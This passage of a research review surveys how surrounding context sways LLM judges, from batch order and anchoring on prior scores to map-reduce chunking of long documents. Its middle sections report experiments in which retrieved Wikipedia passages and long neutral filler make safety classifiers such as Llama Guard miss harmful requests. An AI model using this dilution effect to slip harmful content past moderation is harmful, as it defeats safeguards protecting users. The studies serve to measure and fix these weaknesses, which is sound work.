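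Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and for some the gap was about 90. Accuracy was generally highest when the majority came first, and more than half the models did worst when it was in the middle. The gaps are somewhat inflated because they compare the best and worst of seven orders, most of which had 30 or fewer runs per model. Noise alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 points, but not one of 40 to 90.

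The models may have been skipping texts rather than judging them differently. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72%, the model mainly mentioned consecutive texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model can process text without writing about it, so the traces don't prove that it ignored the rest. But they fit the pattern of errors, and prompts that stressed using every text or suggested counting in groups didn't consistently help. The task asked for only one verdict on the whole set, and requiring a label for every item would at least make omissions visible.

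### Earlier verdicts as context

Experiments on earlier verdicts often find assimilation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the first wrong step in each of several worked solutions. The method joins the solutions and their proposed labels into one text and uses a language model to score how plausible the combination is. Combinations that gave every solution the same label could get spuriously high scores, regardless of where the errors were.

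*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied pipelines that judge many items in one conversation. Models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, content moderation and nutrition, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was already uncertain about the item. Five earlier turns had as much effect as 50, so restarting the conversation every 50 items would not help much. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item.

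An earlier verdict on the same item can have a larger effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, imitated a workflow in which a writer revises a rejected text and a judge scores it again. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, so it held no information about the text. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature.

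The previous score lowered the average for seven of the eight judges, though two of the drops were very small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

The shift may be reasonable, because the judges had no way of knowing that the score was random. A human reviewer who hears that a colleague gave an essay 2 out of 5 may also look harder for faults. But even if the shift is reasonable, the first score influenced the second, so a pipeline shouldn't treat the second as an independent check.

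It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the number itself. Under ordinary anchoring, a previous score of 1 should lower the new score more than a previous score of 3.9 does. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of awarding a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and the size of the previous score made practically no difference. On a summarization task, however, each additional point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. The attempt number may also have contributed, since the researchers introduced it at the same time as the score.

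Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on labels. GPT-4.1 checked 219 marketing campaign messages against a company's rules, with human labels as the standard. When the prompt included a false previous label, accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 verdicts that were correct without the false label, 17 (10.2%) flipped to match it. Some of these flips may be rerun noise, but overall agreement with the false labels also rose, from 11.4% to 18.7%.

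Warning the model to disregard the previous verdict removed the average loss of accuracy on this task. The warning didn't help on a scoring task, where the score fell by 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The most reliable remedy is to leave the previous verdict out of the prompt.

Some designers deliberately anchor a judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored example to the prompt to help the judge use the scale more consistently.

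### Several scores for one item

Judges often rate one text on several dimensions in a single output, so the first rating becomes context for the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries this way. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The order of the ratings also affected GPT-3.5, whose coherence scores agreed best with the experts when coherence came first (a correlation of 0.400) and less well when it came third or fourth (0.359 and 0.368).

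A good essay is often good in several ways, so some correlation between its sub-scores is legitimate. In the essay-scoring audit, Sunkavalli measured halo, the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. Six inexpensive judges scored 125 essays on five dimensions, with either all five dimensions in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced halo for five of the six judges.

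Sunkavalli pre-registered the main audit but added this test later and labels it exploratory. Less halo also doesn't prove that the separate scores are more accurate. Human raters show halo too. In a comparison on two sets of English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of two trained raters. Still, the result supports judging each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs.

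Repeating the same call is not a substitute, because averaging makes a score more stable without making it accurate. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained raters on only one of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays. On another set, it was nearly twice as large (3.54 points against 1.88). Much of the instability that averaging removed came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

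Averaging identical calls does not remove the neighbours' influence, because the neighbours are the same in every call. Changing the neighbours or their order between calls can even out some of that influence. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommended in 2024 judging the same documents in several random orders.

### Which studies measured the noise

Many of these experiments do not include reruns of the identical prompt. The omission matters little for a large shift in one direction, but more for small shifts and counts of flips.

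Batching can also change the amount of noise. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared checking all the criteria in a rubric in one call with checking each criterion in a separate call. In seven of eight settings, repeated calls agreed less often when the judge checked all the criteria together. Accuracy also fell in seven of eight, and the smaller of the two judges became more lenient. A rerun flip rate measured on single items would therefore often understate the noise in a batch. The excess flip rate would then overstate the neighbours' effect, unless the researchers also rerun the batch.

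In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 student reports at temperature zero. The model graded the reports either separately or with all its earlier gradings in the context window, in alphabetical or reverse order. They measured how consistently two sets of grades ranked the students, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.37 between separate and alphabetical grading, and 0.53 between the two orders. Repeated runs of separate grading had a consistency of at least 0.67, but on a larger set of 180 reports.

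Noise in the separate grading probably doesn't explain the drop, because the lower figures compare averages of three runs, which should be steadier than single runs. But grading with a history may be noisier, since one changed grade alters the context for every later report. Zhou and colleagues ran each order three times but did not report how well those runs agreed. The evidence on accuracy is even weaker. Separate grading placed 5 of 12 weak reports in the bottom fifth, while the two orders with a history placed 4 and 3 there.

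| Study | What changed | Reruns of the identical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Quality of the earlier passages | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Quality of the earlier passages; personality | None reported |
| Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | Order of the texts | None reported |
| Pipal and colleagues | Batch size | None |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues, scores | Previous score in the prompt | 100 calls in every condition |
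| Kapetanovic and colleagues, labels | False previous label in the prompt | None reported |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Order of the sub-scores | Measured, but not as a baseline for this test |
| Sunkavalli | Sub-scores in one call or separate calls | Only for the single call |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | Criteria in one call or separate calls | Both conditions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Earlier gradings in the window | Three runs per condition; agreement reported only without a history |

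## Changing the text around an item: experiments with safety classifiers

In the batch experiments, the model also had to judge the items around each one. Often, though, the rest of the window is only background. Many chatbots, for example, use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and copies the best matches into the prompt beside the user's question. A safety classifier that reads the same prompt has to judge one request among several pages of reference text.

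### Harmless passages beside a harmful query

She and her colleagues tested whether such reference text changes the verdict when it has no bearing on safety. They used five classifiers at temperature zero. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open-weight models from OpenAI that the researchers prompted to act as classifiers. The items were 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. For each query, the researchers used a keyword search to pick the five best matches from almost 28 million passages of English Wikipedia. Each classifier judged the query once alone and once with the five passages.

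In a second test, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries with the passages in context. Each classifier then judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages.

The verdicts on queries flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for GPT-oss-120B to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every query was harmful, so any flip to "safe" was a negative flip, and these made up 72% of flips on average. The share of harmful queries that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips were negative, so it missed roughly 19 more queries in every 100 (24% × (0.9 − 0.1)).

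Verdicts on answers flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The answers had no safety labels, so the researchers labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each classifier, and found that 64% went from right to wrong. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but only 33% for Llama Guard 3, where the passages corrected more verdicts than they made wrong. The shares for individual classifiers are rough because the samples are small.

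She and colleagues did not rerun identical prompts to measure and subtract the rate at which verdicts flip by chance, so both averages include that noise. At temperature zero, the noise is probably small for the Llama Guard models, which write little more than "safe" or "unsafe", and larger for the GPT-oss models, which reason before answering.

The direction of the flips is better evidence that the passages had an effect. She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 queries from two benchmarks of harmless questions that sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, and about 67% of those flips again went from "unsafe" to "safe". Noise alone would have sent similar numbers each way. The passages apparently made the classifiers more lenient, which made them more accurate on harmless queries but less accurate on harmful ones.

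The verdicts on answers show no such lean. The researchers checked 200 of these flips by hand (the 150 above and 50 more on answers to harmless queries), and 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Most of the 200 were negative, but most random flips by a mostly accurate classifier would be too. Only reruns could show how many of the flips were noise.

Adding a single passage caused most of the flips. When GPT-oss-20B judged answers, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and peaked at 15.5% with eight. The other classifiers' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. On queries, however, extra passages made a larger share of the flips negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong. Between one passage and ten, that share rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. With one passage, about half of these two classifiers' flips corrected errors, so many verdicts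 changed without making the classifiers much less accurate.

Random passages often caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones. When the classifiers judged answers, four of the five had flip rates 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages than with relevant ones. When they judged queries, three had lower flip rates with random passages, but Llama Guard 4 had a higher rate and Llama Guard 2 a slightly higher one. Most of the effect seems to come from adding encyclopedia text, whatever its subject.

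Two remedies helped little. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason at greater length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on answers, and GPT-oss-20B often ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict. Telling the classifiers to ignore any retrieved passages reduced flips on answers for all five and on queries for three, but on queries a larger share of the remaining flips were negative for four of the five.

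### Dilution and length

Adding passages makes the text longer and the item a smaller part of it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these two effects. They took short samples that 17 public benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and placed each one inside neutral Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. They discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several classifiers flagged. For comparison, they also repeated an unsafe sample until it reached the same length, which kept the harmful share at 100% as the text grew.

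They tested 13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the share of unsafe samples that five of these models each detected inside the neutral text.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
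| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

Across the 13 models, average detection fell from 76% in the shortest texts to 25% in the longest. Accuracy on safe samples rose by only 1.3 points on average, so length mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", as the Wikipedia passages had done for queries. Some of the loss came from unreadable outputs rather than changed judgments, because the study counts these outputs as errors. They made up about 40% of WildGuard's outputs in the longest texts.

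In the texts that repeated the unsafe sample, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 points in the neutral text. By this measure, the sample's shrinking share accounts for about two-thirds of the decline in the neutral text, and length accounts for the rest. This split is approximate and may understate the effect of length, because a text with hundreds of copies of a harmful sample offers hundreds of chances to detect it.

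Chen, Wu and Hu ran the classifiers at temperature zero and, like She and colleagues, did not measure a rerun baseline. They compared detection rates and did not count flips on individual samples. Neither choice undermines the main result, because a one-directional loss of 51 points is far larger than the noise that rerun studies find. Detection also fell by 33 to 41 points when they tested six of the classifiers with chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the detection rates of four safeguards fell by at least 25 points when longer harmless text accompanied the harmful text.

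Filler on the same topic as the sample raised detection by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. This is compatible with the finding that relevant passages often cause more flips, because flips include both corrections and errors, while detection rises only when the classifier catches more harmful samples.

Position also affected detection, especially in longer texts. In user prompts, the classifiers detected samples at the beginning or end more often than samples in between. The gap was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. In model responses, the classifiers detected samples at the very beginning most often, and the same gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points.

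### Why the harmful part loses influence

Chen, Wu and Hu trace the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its window. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured the weights at the last token before the verdict in six classifiers. Between the shortest and longest texts, the total weight on the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3 to 5, while the weight on the filler grew. The sample's weight fell much less than its share of the words, which dropped by a factor of 128.

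As the weight on harmful content fell, the gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed. The verdict becomes "safe" once the "safe" score is the higher of the two. In the texts made of repeated samples, the weight did not fall and the gap showed no general decline.

These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. When they hid the filler from the model and left only the harmful sample visible, detection in texts of 8,192 words or more rose from 48% to 70%. Leaving an equally short stretch of filler visible instead lowered detection to 24%, so shortening the text was not enough by itself. They then multiplied the weight on the harmful sample by eight in the 5% of attention heads (components that each compute their own set of weights) that most consistently favoured it. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help.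 The selected heads evidently matter, but boosting them recovers only a small part of the detection lost to dilution.

### Harmful sentences in a list

A verdict on a whole text doesn't show whether the classifier missed the harmful part or misjudged it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open-weight models a numbered mix of harmful and harmless sentences from three collections of online posts and comments, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The main tests used 600 to 6,000 tokens of sentences, with 128 random selections for each setting. The models also judged the same sentences one at a time.

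The models flagged too many sentences when they saw each one alone. LLaMA-3 caught 98% of toxic comments this way, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When the sentences were in a list, the models flagged roughly the right number but often the wrong ones, and they missed more of the harmful sentences. In the shorter lists, however, a larger share of LLaMA-3's flags could be correct. A verdict on an isolated sentence is therefore a poor standard of truth, even though it involves no dilution.

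To isolate dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. The models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of their flags was correct. The drop in harmful sentences found is the better evidence of dilution, because it could not occur unless verdicts on existing sentences changed. The share of correct flags would fall even without such changes, since every added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm.

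The models usually did best on harmful sentences near the beginning of the list and worst on those near the end. This only partly matches the pattern in *LongGuard*, where models did well on content at the end of a prompt, so the effect of position probably depends on the model and the task. The models also recognized explicit abuse more reliably than implicit hostility. When Qwen-2.5 judged hate speech one sentence at a time, it caught 89% of the explicit sentences and 69% of the implicit ones.

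### Judging a long text in windows

If dilution causes most of the loss, an obvious remedy is to give the classifier less text at a time. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open-weight classifier for user prompts, describes how to do this with overlapping windows. The software moves a window of fixed length along the text by a set distance, the stride. The classifier judges each window separately, and an any-flag rule combines the verdicts. For a text longer than one window:

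number of calls = 1 + (text length − window length) / stride, with the fraction rounded up

With windows of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048, a text of 10,000 tokens takes about four calls, compared with three for windows of the same size without overlap. The overlap ensures that any passage of up to 2,048 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. Most of the text also gets two verdicts, each with different surrounding text. Smaller windows need more calls. With windows of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, the same text takes 19.

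The report gives the method's costs but does not test its accuracy. It recommends the method mainly for background monitoring, where delay matters less than in live screening. The developers trained the classifier on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. A 4,096-token window is more than three times that long, so dilution could occur inside each window.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested six classifiers on the same texts, both whole and split into chunks that didn't overlap. A split text counted as flagged if the classifier flagged any of its chunks. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts detected with the share of flags that are correct. It also gives the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts flagged.

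| Text length in words | F1, whole text | F1, 64-word chunks | F1, 512-word chunks | False alarms, 64-word chunks | False alarms, 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 83 | 81 | 82 | 22% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 74 | 80 | 78 | 31% | 17% |
| 4,096 | 60 | 80 | 78 | 44% | 22% |
| 16,384 | 49 | 77 | 78 | 64% | 30% |
| 32,768 | 40 | 76 | 78 | 75% | 35% |

Splitting did not help with 256-word texts. A 512-word limit leaves these texts whole, yet the score was still one point lower than with whole-text inspection. A one-point difference can therefore come from something other than splitting, perhaps from how the software reassembles the text.

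In the longest texts, splitting nearly doubled F1, but F1 makes splitting look better than it is. Harmful samples were present in 58% of the test texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73. At 32,768 words, splitting into 64-word chunks scored barely higher than that, because each extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. Using 512-word chunks distinguished harmful from harmless texts much better, but the false-alarm rate of 35% would still be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 1 long text in 100 were harmful, then among 10,000 texts the system would flag about 3,460 harmless ones and at most 100 harmful ones.

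In the version the researchers recommend, the classifier first judges the whole text. If the verdict is "safe", the software splits the text into chunks of the size that worked best in earlier tests for that length and type of text, or leaves it whole if splitting didn't help. Across all lengths, this raised the average F1 from 65 to 82, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 29% and processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens. The benefit depended heavily on the classifier. Over five sets of test texts, two NVIDIA models gained about 40 points on average, while PolyGuard gained nothing and Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 points.

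The second remedy leaves the text whole and makes the attention heads that favour harmful content concentrate their weights more sharply. It raised F1 to 76, with a false-alarm rate of 22%, and took less computation than chunking on the longer texts. Neither remedy requires retraining, but this one requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have.

*AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, reports another case of frequent false alarms with chunks. Its comparison included Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that can read only 512 tokens at a time. The researchers ran it over overlapping chunks and kept the highest score, which amounts to an any-flag rule. It wrongly flagged 17% of harmless samples in a set of public benchmarks as attempts to manipulate a model, but 71% in a test of AI agents' work records, some of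 them up to 32,000 tokens long. Chunking may not be the main reason, because the texts also differed in kind. One larger classifier, for which the paper mentions no chunking, flagged 90% of the harmless records.

### The cost of a short window

A short window removes dilution by removing context, but the right verdict may depend on some of that context. A classifier given a slur without the surrounding court report may wrongly flag it. It may also miss a sentence that is abusive only because an earlier post names its target. Wider windows reduce both risks but bring back some dilution. Overlapping windows help only when the relevant context is close enough to fit in the same window as the item.

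The *LongGuard* comparison can't show how much chunking suffers from losing context, because its filler was irrelevant by design. Removing the filler took away nothing the classifier needed, which favours chunking. Two of the other test sets are slightly more informative. Their samples came from collections of model-written answers that averaged about 680 and 810 words, longer than the largest chunk, so chunking often split the sample itself. The recommended version still raised F1 from 52 to 78 on one set and from 54 to 76 on the other. But a long harmful answer may contain several passages that are recognizably harmful on their own, so these results are weak evidence of how well chunking handles a quotation whose meaning depends on a sentence two pages earlier.

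The recommended version also corrects errors in only one direction. It rechecks texts that the classifier called "safe" as a whole, and a single flagged chunk overturns that verdict. When the classifier flags a chunk because it lacks context, the method does not recheck the chunk with more of the surrounding text. Doing so could reduce false alarms, but Chen, Wu and Hu did not test this.

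## Splitting one document: summarization, question answering and classification

A long report or novel differs from the padded texts used to test safety classifiers because the answer to a question may depend on several passages. Splitting the document can put those passages in separate calls.

### Dependent chunks and conflicting chunks

Zhou and colleagues' LLM×MapReduce paper describes two problems that splitting a document creates. Inter-chunk dependency occurs when the evidence is spread across several chunks and none is enough alone. Inter-chunk conflict occurs when different chunks lead to contradictory answers, and the reduce step has to choose between them.

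*ToM* describes a later system with nearly the same output format, and a worked example in it involves both. The question is who stole a diamond necklace from a museum, and the document has three chunks.

| Chunk | Main facts | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone drugged the guard's coffee, and the thief avoided every motion sensor | Unknown | 6 |
| 2 | There are three suspects; one of them, Alex Turner, is a former security consultant who claims to have been at a bar | Insufficient evidence | 7 |
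| 3 | Turner left the bar in time to reach the museum, had bought sedatives, and left fingerprints on a coffee cup | Alex Turner | 9 |

A model that reads only chunk 2 has no reason to reject the alibi, and the coffee cup in chunk 3 means more to a reader who knows how the thief disabled the guard. Each call returns its facts and reasoning along with its answer, so the reduce step can connect them. It first combines chunks 1 and 2, which makes Turner the likely thief with a confidence of 6, and then adds chunk 3, which settles who did it. If the calls had returned only answers, a majority vote would have named no one, because two of the three chunks produced no name.

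The score of 7 for chunk 2 is a reasonable judgment of that chunk, which doesn't contain enough evidence, but it would be a mistake to count it as a vote of 7 against Turner.

Separate calls may also use the confidence scale differently. To make the scores comparable, Zhou and colleagues put the same scored examples in every prompt. In one example, a short text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that Jerry can swim scores 5 out of 5, the claim that he will become an athlete scores 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess scores 0. These scores measure how well a chunk supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If chunk 2 had stated as fact that Turner spent the whole night at the bar, the false alibi could have scored 5.

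Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on long documents with and without these components. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Version | Retrieval | English texts | Debugging code | Finding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| No calibration | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| No calibration or structured output | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

The structured output made a larger difference than calibration. Removing calibration lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points, while then removing the structure as well lowered them by another 12 to 34 points on every task except retrieval. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the drop from removing calibration may be noise.

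*ToM* reports a larger effect when the confidence scores are removed altogether, with scores falling by 5 to 8 points on five benchmarks. However, its baseline figures appear to mix two models. The paper labels the test as DeepSeek-V3, but four of the five baseline figures match its main results for GPT-4o. Against DeepSeek-V3's own results, four of the losses remain, but the 7-point loss on multiple-choice questions becomes a 1-point gain.

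### Three sources of loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to separate the damage done by splitting from other errors. They start with the score of a perfect answer and ask what share of it survives each of three stages:

- Splitting: the best score that any reduce step could reach from perfect chunk outputs, divided by the score of a perfect answer.
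- Combining: the score of the actual reduce step on perfect chunk outputs, divided by that best score.
- Model errors: the score of the actual reduce step on the real chunk outputs, divided by its score on perfect ones.

The product of the three shares is the share that the whole system keeps. Xu and colleagues define each loss as the negative logarithm of a share, which turns the product into a sum:

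total loss = splitting loss + combining loss + model loss

If each stage keeps 90% of the score, the system keeps 0.9³, or about 73%. Each loss is 0.105, and the total is 0.316. The equation holds for any system because the intermediate scores cancel out, so it isn't an empirical finding. Its terms are hard to measure because nobody has the perfect chunk outputs. The equation still helps identify which remedies could help. For example, a better model can't reduce the splitting loss.

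Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of chunk outputs with the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 9 and 12, and the other contains 5, 8 and 10. The correct answer is 5. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the reduce step receives only 9 and 8, so it can't find the answer. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the reduce step receives 3, 9, 5 and 8 and can find it.

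In their system, a planner model reads the original question and writes instructions for the chunk calls and the reduce step. Its prompts scored better than simple hand-written ones on number finding and multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller combining loss. By their definitions, though, failing to pass on a number from any chunk call counts as a splitting loss, because even a perfect reduce step couldn't recover it.

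For arithmetic, a planner can work out in advance what the call on each chunk must return. This is harder for prose, because a fact's importance may depend on chunks outside that call's context window. A model summarizing the second chunk of the museum story might reasonably leave out the alibi as an unverified detail.

Xu and colleagues also prove that chunking has a lower loss than one long call on sufficiently long inputs if two conditions hold. First, the single call's loss must grow faster than linearly with input length. Second, the loss that each chunk adds, including its share of the splitting and combining losses, must stay below a fixed limit. The loss from chunking then grows at most linearly, so the single call's loss eventually exceeds it.

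The proof doesn't establish how long the input has to be, or that chunking works well at that length. When the loss grows in proportion to length, the surviving share of the score shrinks exponentially, so both methods could be poor by then. The first condition also doesn't always hold in the range that matters. GPT-4o was right every time when looking up one value in a list, even with 128,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 91% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000.

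### Results by task

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on inputs of 128,000 tokens at temperature zero. The table gives the score for one call and the range across seven chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The scores are accuracy, except for open questions, which use F1 (here, overlap with the correct answer), and summaries, which use ROUGE (shared wording with a reference summary).

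| Task | GPT-4o-mini, one call | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama-3.1-70B, one call | Llama-3.1-70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Finding the kth largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
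| Naming a masked speaker in a dialogue | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

The evidence for chunking is strongest for lookup and number finding, where every chunk size beat a single call. On number finding, both models using chunks of any size also beat the stronger GPT-4o using a single call (0.33).

For the language tasks, the result depends on the chunk size. At the best size, chunking beat a single call on question answering and summarization, but this comparison favours chunking because the best of seven scores was picked after the fact. On open questions, Llama beat its single-call score only with chunks of 16,000 tokens and tied it with chunks of 8,000. But a developer can often find a good size with a small test. When Xu and colleagues tried each size on five random documents, the size they picked scored within 0.04 of the best in all six cases.

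Chunking never beat a single call on the speaker task, which requires following how the characters interact. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, almost as high as with one call. Accuracy should rise with chunk size in this way when splitting the document causes most of the loss.

In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from chunking long visual documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 817 questions about 115 documents of 100 pages or more, which it read as page images. Because the service accepts at most 100 images per request, the single-call version merged pages into shared images at a lower resolution. The chunked version kept the pages separate, answered the question for each chunk of up to 100 pages, and then combined the answers. The chunked version scored 0.193 and the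 single call scored 0.204, a difference well within the margin of error, so the higher resolution didn't measurably improve accuracy.

Ak and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty is inherent in reading documents this long as images. They point out that the single-call method scored 0.444 on documents under 100 pages, but those were different documents with different questions, so the score doesn't show how much accuracy chunking could have restored.

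Two other results in the paper suggest that smaller chunks might have helped Sonnet, though Ak and colleagues did not test them. The long documents averaged 121 pages, so a typical one became two chunks, at least one of them over 60 pages. On another benchmark, Sonnet's accuracy with page images fell sharply beyond about 50 pages. When a locally run model read every page as a separate image in one call, its accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points across document lengths.

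### Where the cuts fall in a summary

In summarization, each fact in the document is an item, and the verdict is whether it appears in the summary. A map-reduce pipeline selects facts twice, first from each chunk and then from the combined chunk summaries. A minor event may be kept if little else happens in its chunk, but dropped if the chunk boundary moves and the same chunk now includes a murder.

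A direct test would summarize a document in 4,000-token chunks, summarize it again with every cut moved 2,000 tokens later, and compare which facts appear in the two summaries. It would also run each version more than once, because some facts would appear in one summary and not another even with identical cuts. None of the studies discussed here does this.

The closest evidence comes from varying the chunk size, which moves the cuts but also changes how much text the model reads at once. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama's ROUGE score for summaries rose from 0.16 with 1,000-token chunks to 0.28 at 8,000 tokens, then fell to 0.21 at 64,000. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.08 with the smallest chunks, 0.29 at 4,000 tokens and 0.19 at 32,000. How a pipeline splits a book therefore affects how closely the summary matches the reference.

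These scores don't show which facts changed. Two summaries with different facts can get the same ROUGE score, and rewording a summary can change its score without changing its facts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.15 with both 4,000-token and 16,000-token chunks, but the summaries may still have contained different facts.

Overlapping chunks should help if cuts do their damage mainly by separating neighbouring sentences. When Xu and colleagues overlapped Llama's chunks by 1,000 tokens, the summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 with 16,000-token chunks but fell from 0.23 to 0.19 with 4,000-token chunks. The score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with the larger chunks and from 0.55 to 0.53 with the smaller ones. They describe the changes as mixed and generally marginal, but the drop of 0.09 is not marginal. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of that drop the overlap caused.

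The chunk-size test in *ToM* used shorter documents, averaging 4,900 tokens, and questions instead of summaries. GPT-4o scored 57.4 with 500-token chunks, 59.3 with 1,000-token chunks and 55.8 with 4,000-token chunks. *ToM* attributes the lower score for small chunks to ideas being split between chunks. The system may also have missed part of the document. In its standard configuration, it reads only the seven chunks most relevant to the question, which would be at most 3,500 tokens at the smallest size.

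### Parallel and sequential reading

In all these tests of chunking, the first calls read their chunks independently. A sequential pipeline instead passes the output for each chunk to the next call. This could help with dependency, since a model that reaches the third chunk of the museum story would already have notes on the drugged coffee and the alibi. But it also makes each reading depend on the earlier ones, so a mistake or an overemphasized theme in one reading can carry into later ones.

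*Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) compared the two approaches on interviews with 82 people about privacy at work. Each transcript had about 8,000 to 13,000 words. Six models extracted themes from whole transcripts, from chunks processed in sequence and from chunks processed in parallel. The study compared the models' themes with a list that two researchers had agreed on.

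| Measure | Whole transcript | Sequential chunks | Parallel chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themes missed by LLaMA-1B | 36.8% | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| Themes missed by ChatGPT 5.2 | 22.8% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Average overlap between repeated runs | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The overlap is the number of themes that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either run. Processing the chunks in parallel produced a more complete and more repeatable set of themes.

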